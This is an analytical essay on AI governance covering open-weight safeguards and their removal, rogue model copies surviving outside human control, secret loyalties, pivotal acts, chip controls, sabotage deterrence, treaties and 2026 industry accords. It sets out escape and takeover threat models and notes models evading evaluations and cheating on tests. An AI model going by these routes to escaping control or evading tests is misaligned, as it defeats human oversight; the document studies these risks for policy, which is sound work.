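Another approach is to make a finished model resist harmful retraining. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported safeguards that survived hundreds of steps of such retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) found that small changes to such tests could make the safeguards fail. This is a serious weakness because a real attacker can keep trying variations until one works.

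Even a perfect filter would protect people only from the filtered model. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same hacking test, so an attacker who finds Kimi too limited can download DeepSeek's model instead. One publisher's caution does little unless the publishers of equally capable models are cautious too.

### Whether a modified model undoes the leader's success

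Aligning a closed model aligns every copy that customers use, but if the developer publishes the weights, only the copies that nobody changes are sure to stay aligned. Someone who trains away a copy's refusals can get its help with harmful tasks, which is misuse rather than an AI takeover. But a user could also train a copy to seek power, either maliciously or by accident while training it to do something else. Every copy also inherits any hidden flaw in the original.

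Such copies would also face one fewer obstacle if they tried to survive outside human control. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of the company, while an open model's weights are already on computers around the world, and no company can shut down every copy. A rogue copy would still need money and chips, and would have to hide from the authorities.

How dangerous a badly aligned open-weight model would be depends on what it had to do. To build lasting influence, it would have to make money, do research and find allies while competing with aligned systems that were months more advanced and had far more computing power. The strategy-stealing argument suggests that it would end up with roughly the small share of influence it started with. It could then be enough for the leader or a few careful companies to succeed, even if thousands of people were running badly aligned models.

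That superiority helps much less against a single act of destruction. A model that can help somebody design a pathogen doesn't lose this ability when a better model comes out. The better model protects people only if they have already used it to prepare detectors, masks and treatments. The risk of this kind of harm depends on the absolute capability of open models, which rises with almost every major release. Once open models are capable enough for one user to cause a catastrophe, alignment has a weakest-link condition unless a defence is already in place.

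The autumn's cyberattacks were an early and much milder test of how society copes. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his views in October after researchers disclosed a run of critical software flaws. To him, reports that emergency responders were strained looked like "the system working". He may be right about software, which people can repair after an attack, but an engineered epidemic would leave less room to learn while responding.

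Open weights can also make alignment easier. Some safety research is possible only with access to a model's weights, and AISI does some of this research on open models. If the leader published a well-aligned model, latecomers could build on it instead of training their own, and get its alignment with almost no extra effort. So far, though, the companies whose models cheated least in Gray Swan's tests keep their best models closed. GLM-5.2, meanwhile, attempted every hazardous task it was given, which suggests that abilities spread faster than safeguards.

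### A check on rulers, and a tool for them

Open weights weaken exclusive access. A president could order American companies to cut off a newspaper, a court or a state government from their models, but couldn't take away a model those institutions had already downloaded. They could use it to search documents for signs of a plot, secure their own computers and plan a response, without any company seeing what they asked.

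Publishing a model's weights also makes a secret loyalty harder to hide. A company can delete its own old models but not the copies on other people's machines, so somebody could still test one years later, as Davidson hoped. Auditing would be easier with the training data as well, which open developers mostly don't release.

Open weights are a limited check on power grabs in the country that leads in AI. Plotters there might be using internal models that are further ahead of open ones than published estimates suggest, and automated research could widen the gap. Publishing weights also gives others the model but not the computing power to run it at the same scale. A newspaper with 20 chips might run one copy of a model while the government runs thousands.

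The would-be ruler can download the model too. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, but nobody can refuse the user of a downloaded model. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's open models on American servers, and that one of them summarises about 250,000 customer support cases and calls every day. Airbnb told investigators that it had no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and had paid none of them. A security service could summarise tapped phone calls in much the same way, also without an agreement or payment. So could a faction of the army or a militia that no AI company would accept as a customer.

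To compare the two effects, let m be the chance that somebody has the means to seize power and tries, and b the chance that others stop the attempt. The risk is then

m(1 − b).

In the leading country, presidents and executives can already get better models than they could download, so open weights hardly change m but raise b. If m is 0.10 and b rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the risk falls from 5% to 4%. In a smaller state without an AI company of its own, open weights might raise m from 0.02 to 0.10. Even with the same rise in b, the risk there grows from 1% to 4%. These figures are invented, but open weights probably do raise m more in smaller states like this than in the leading country.

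At the frontier, then, open weights do more to check a would-be ruler than to help one, although the check may be weak. In a smaller state, the ruler probably gains more from open weights than his opponents do. He already commands the police and the ministries and may own most of the data centres. A months-old model is good enough for watching dissidents or replacing disloyal clerks. His opponents can run the same model, but they can't install it in the offices he controls. The ruler gains less if another government would have sold him AI anyway, as Davidson expects China eventually to do.

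Open weights make it much harder to prevent every seizure of a country, but they don't make a global seizure much more likely. A ruler who used an open model to seize a small country would still be months behind the frontier and short of chips, and so unlikely to go on to dominate the world.

### Dependence on Chinese models

The people who publish a model may also gain power through it. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the results of an investigation by two Republican committee chairs, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino. They compare China's open models to the cheap network equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to American carriers, which Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. A model is harder to trace than that equipment because people can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.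 DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model could take six months.

Their report also warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. A government that planted a secret loyalty in a popular open model could reach thousands of foreign products and offices without signing a contract. But users would hold the weights, so they could test the model for as long as they liked and retrain it, which customers of a closed model can't do. Running the model on their own servers would also keep most of their data away from its developer.

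Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairs want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want products to list their AI components, and they call for an American open-weight initiative. These measures could reduce dependence on China, but they would not limit what a criminal or a foreign ruler can download. A successful American initiative would give both another model to choose from.

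Mozilla notes that Washington debated a ban on open weights in 2026 and decided against it. A ban on American publishers alone would have left the leading open models available, because Chinese companies make them. A dangerous ability stays out of open models only if every developer that has it withholds it, which makes this a weakest-link problem. Beijing may solve part of the problem for its own reasons, since it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Open models would then lag further behind closed ones, but people would keep using the models they had already downloaded.

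## Stopping other developers, and the power this requires

If one careless developer can cause a catastrophe, somebody could stop the careless ones instead of waiting for them all to become careful. Proposals differ mainly in who would stop them. An aligned AI could do so in a single operation, a government could control chips, rival states could threaten to sabotage one another's projects, or nearly all states could act together under a treaty.

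### A single decisive act

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, he argued that aligning one system does not save anyone if someone else builds an unaligned one a year later. He concluded that while only one or a few actors have AGI, one of them must perform a "pivotal act" that prevents this. He gave what is now the usual example, destroying the world's GPUs, to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be, and doesn't recommend it as a plan.

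Yudkowsky also thinks there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that an AI too limited to do great harm could perform. If he is right, developers who attempt a pivotal act would have to rely on an AI that could take over the world if they had made a mistake.

A pivotal act would make the leader's success enough for everyone, but only by imposing the leader's decision on all the others. To burn the world's GPUs, for example, a company would have to destroy property in every country with a data centre, defeat any government that resisted, and keep people from rebuilding. A company that could do this could also overthrow its own government. Its executives might give up their power afterwards, but nobody could force them to. Even planning a pivotal act is dangerous, because governments and rivals that learn of the plan have a reason to race, or to attack the company before its AI is ready.

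### Controlling chips and models

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a less drastic way to limit who can build dangerous AI. Governments would treat AI chips somewhat like uranium, tracking where they go and cracking down on smuggling. Chips could report their location or stop working outside approved areas. Developers would also have to guard the weights of their best models.

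Very few companies make the most advanced chips, so governments could control most of the supply through a few factories. This works less well against a country that makes its own chips, as China does through Huawei, and hardly at all against people who have already downloaded a capable model. It also gets harder each year, as developers learn to train equally good models with less computing power.

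A government could use the same approach against companies at home. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that the US Defense Production Act lets the president control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. A president might use it to claim so much computing power for a government project that no company could train a frontier model. It is disputed whether this would work without approval from Congress or the courts. Hegseth threatened to use this law against Anthropic, and a president with the power to shut down careless developers could also use it against developers that refuse his demands.

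### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's main proposal is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which they model on nuclear deterrence. If one state seems about to build an AI that would let it dominate the others, its rivals disable the project. A state that expects this has little reason to try to build such an AI. The rivals might start with cyberattacks or covert sabotage, and could go as far as firing missiles at data centres.

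The paper says a crude version of this is already the default, since the largest training runs need enormous, visible facilities and a single determined rival may be enough to stop a run. To make the standoff more stable, it recommends that states build data centres away from cities, agree on which projects count as threatening, and allow inspections. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, calls this a "Threat of Sabotage" regime and also looks for ways to stabilise it.

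Deterrence doesn't give any one state power over all the others, which is its main advantage over a pivotal act. Sabotaging a rival's project prevents the project's AI from escaping control and the rival from using it to rule the world. But foreign sabotage doesn't help citizens whose own president seizes power with weaker AI, and states can sabotage only the projects they know about.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine when a state could race to superintelligence without provoking an attack. They assume, as supporters of a race do, that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. In that case, a rival would hold back only if it didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. Otherwise, they warn, it might risk a limited strike before the AI was ready. They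 think a project on the necessary scale probably couldn't stay secret.

Real governments may be less decisive. They might not realise how close a rival is, or they might know and still not go to war over a danger that many people doubt. North Korea got nuclear weapons because nobody was willing to go far enough to stop it. Sabotage might also delay a rival by only a few months, and it could become harder as AI takes over the research, because foreign spies would have fewer employees to recruit.

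### Limiting training everywhere

In 2024, Otto Barten's Existential Risk Observatory proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Its signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would stop dangerous training once AI came too close to escaping human control. Public AI safety institutes would judge when AI had reached that point. Countries might be more willing to sign because they would give up little until the danger was near. But the institutes would have to recognise the danger in time, and their tests become less reliable as models get better at detecting them.

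MIRI proposes a halt without waiting for a warning. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set out a much more detailed agreement. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

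The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

- It bans new training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many.
- Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Any cluster of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
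- Governments restrict research into better general-purpose training methods and more efficient AI chips.

The limit on unmonitored chips makes the training limit hard to break in secret. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second, so a training run of 10²⁴ operations would take them two years at full speed. The chip limit would also affect people who only want to use a large model. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, needs about 19 H100s, so anyone running it would have to accept inspectors.

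The research restrictions are the most controversial part, but the other limits would soon fail without them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. After four years at that rate, a training run that once needed 10²⁴ operations would need about 1/81 as many, and 16 H100s could finish it in nine days. The draft therefore provides for interviewing researchers, checking where they work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

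The United States and China would initially run the agreement through an Executive Council, and both would have to approve any new decision. Countries that stayed out would lose access to AI chips. If one tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. Four countries now have nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed it, and North Korea left. The draft agreement calls for a stronger commitment than that treaty's, on the grounds that a single failure could be fatal.

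The draft may already be somewhat out of date. According to Scher and colleagues, existing models in August 2025 didn't obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. Now that OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks unaided, inspectors would also have to check how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues expected to be harder and perhaps impossible.

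The political will doesn't exist either, as the draft admits. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) appeared on 2 October, days after President Trump hosted Xi Jinping at a state dinner.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful because they think the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint to a race but fears that the other will race. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both states racing at 2, and holding back alone at 0. It should hold back if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too, and inspections could give it that confidence. If it valued racing alone at 5 instead, it would be in a prisoner's dilemma and, however much it trusted its rival, would hold back only if breaking the agreement carried a penalty.

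### Whether somebody must have this power

A commenter on 80,000 Hours' profile of extreme power concentration argued that some concentration is the price of safety. Suppose AI makes it possible to design cheap weapons against which there is no good defence. Somebody then has to keep that kind of AI away from most people, which means finding hidden training runs and overpowering whoever protects them. As training gets cheaper, there are more places to search, so the enforcer needs more power. The commenter found the alternatives inadequate on their own:

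- Defences would have to work against every cheap weapon that a superintelligence could design. People would also have to install them before the AI spread, because nobody could take it back.
- Deterrence has worked among a few nuclear powers. With thousands of armed actors, some would want to use their weapons and others would misjudge their opponents.
- Controlling the ingredients of weapons might mean watching every biology laboratory in the world, including secret ones. An authority that could do this could have restricted the AI instead.

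The commenter concluded that having only a few superintelligences, which obey their owners, is safest, and expected the United States and China to stop everyone else from building more. People would then need to widen political control over those few, for example by letting Congress vote on an AI's priorities. Another participant agreed that some concentration, perhaps a lot, was probably necessary, but thought strategic power could be spread more widely if nobody was far ahead and people built strong defences.

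This disagreement is partly about how bad a dictatorship would be. Let r be the amount by which an enforcer reduces the chance of a catastrophe, and u the added chance that the enforcer seizes power. Let w be the harm of such a seizure as a fraction of the harm of the catastrophe. The enforcer is worth having if

r > u × w.

Suppose stopping other developers cuts the risk of extinction by 10 percentage points but raises the risk of dictatorship by 20 points. It is then worth doing only if the dictatorship would be less than half as bad as extinction.

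The commenter believed w was very low. The future could be so rich that even a slightly generous ruler would give everyone an excellent life, although such a ruler might end moral progress by making his own views permanent. This is the weakest part of the argument, because it relies on the goodwill of a ruler no one could remove, and people who seize absolute power are probably less generous than average. But the argument can hold even if w isn't nearly zero, because people who dread dictatorship might still accept it if extinction is likely enough without an enforcer.

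An enforcer with a superintelligence would also be hard for its own country to control. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would give the people in charge of it unprecedented power at home. A race makes this worse, because the project has to move quickly and in secret, without public debate.

The MIRI draft would avoid some of this danger, because its inspectors could enforce a ban on superintelligence without having one themselves, using satellites, access to data centres and the ordinary power of states. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence. This is a good argument for acting early, because once somebody has built a superintelligence in secret, ordinary state power may not be enough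 to stop it.

### Needing less power, or sharing it

Better defences would reduce the need for policing. The commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile partly accepted this, because each new defence lets people safely share more capable AI. For instance, if masks and clean air could stop an engineered epidemic, governments would have less reason to restrict models that can provide detailed information about pathogens. Scher and colleagues worry about the period before defences are ready, and the slow repairs in Project Glasswing support their concern.

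Several states could also share the power to enforce. Suppose each member of a council would approve a justified intervention with probability 0.9 and an abusive one with probability 0.2, and that they decide independently. One state acting alone carries out 90% of the justified interventions and 20% of the abusive ones. Two states that must agree carry out 81% and 4%. If five must agree, they carry out almost no abusive interventions, but they also fail to act in about four out of ten cases where they should. Adding the second member therefore prevents most of the abuse while blocking few justified interventions, and adding later members helps less. This doesn't protect countries without a seat if the members agree to exploit them. For example, a council of the United States and China might be very good at preventing either from dominating the other but still protect other countries badly.

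Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would happen if the first AGI project got so far ahead that it became a world government in practice. The project could prevent others from building superintelligence by persuasion, sabotage or force. The project's board would decide what the AI should do whenever the AI's written principles were unclear. Forethought tentatively favours a project led by governments, since a company's AI might answer to the company's chief executive. Several governments should share control, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian.

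Forethought would limit membership to democracies, although it stresses that its suggestions are weakly held and apply only to this scenario. It argues that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number with a say by a hundred million, while then including all eight billion multiplies it by only about 80. It also cites a survey in which 64% of people across 24 countries thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project.

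Forethought's coalition would exclude autocracies, while MIRI's Executive Council would give China a veto. A treaty to halt AI development can't work without China, because China could build AI itself. A coalition that intends to build AGI and may end up governing the world has a strong reason to keep autocracies out, but the excluded countries might steal the model, neglect safety in their own projects or attack. Forethought proposes giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. It also proposes that the project's members agree in advance to renegotiate its governance after a fixed number of years, as the founders of the satellite organisation Intelsat did. It's hard to see who could enforce either promise against a project that could defeat every army.

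The remaining option is to build checks into the project itself. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models. Both staff and leaders could order an emergency pause. Employees could raise objections anonymously through a representative, and someone would have to resolve each complaint rather than just record it. Internal auditors would check how the project managed its risks, a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe, and a third body would prepare for crises, including an attempted power grab by insiders.

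These checks would probably work better against the project's director than against the president, because the government would own the project and reports of dangerous capabilities would go to executive branch officials as well as to the board. *AI-enabled coups* therefore emphasizes people outside the project, such as legislators, courts, and auditors with AI good enough to find a secret loyalty. The commenter on the 80,000 Hours profile thought most of the danger of a coup would come from the project's early leaders, so Congress would have to create the checks before those leaders had a powerful AI.

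### Whom the rules of 2026 cover

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI) commits developers to much less than any of these plans would. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the president and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed it on 29 September. The companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system.

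None of this is legally binding, though Trump called the accord morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up Trump's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated the draft.

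The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

The European Union has a voluntary code with a law behind it. The European Commission published its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* in July 2025 to help developers comply with the EU's AI Act. The act applies to companies that offer models in the EU even if they don't sign the code. Here is how the accord compares with the Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025:

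| | White House Accord | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developers that signed | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, SpaceX | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral; xAI signed only the safety and security chapter |
| Leading Western developers that did not | Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | Meta |
| Chinese open-weight developers that did not | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai |

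Both lists include the three companies closest to the frontier in late 2026 and leave out the makers of the strongest open models. Microsoft and Amazon did not join the accord, though *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other executives agreed to it. Two months later, Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model. The AI Act also covers developers who haven't signed the code, and its safety duties apply to the most capable open models. But a foreign developer with no business in Europe has little reason to fear a European fine, and Europeans can still download its model.

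Neither set of rules does much about a company's own leaders. The dangers Mascellino lists in the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, misalignment, and models that break into systems unintentionally. An auditor looking for misalignment might find a secret loyalty, and could report it to the board committee without going through the chief executive. This would help less at a company like Meta, where Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the board. The EU code requires protection against insiders who might steal or tamper with a model. That protection could stop an engineer, but a chief executive who supervises the security team could probably get around it.

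Governments face even fewer limits. The accord is a list of promises by companies, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force that negotiated its deadlines. The AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. A president or prime minister could order an army of AI systems loyal to himself without breaking the accord or the code.
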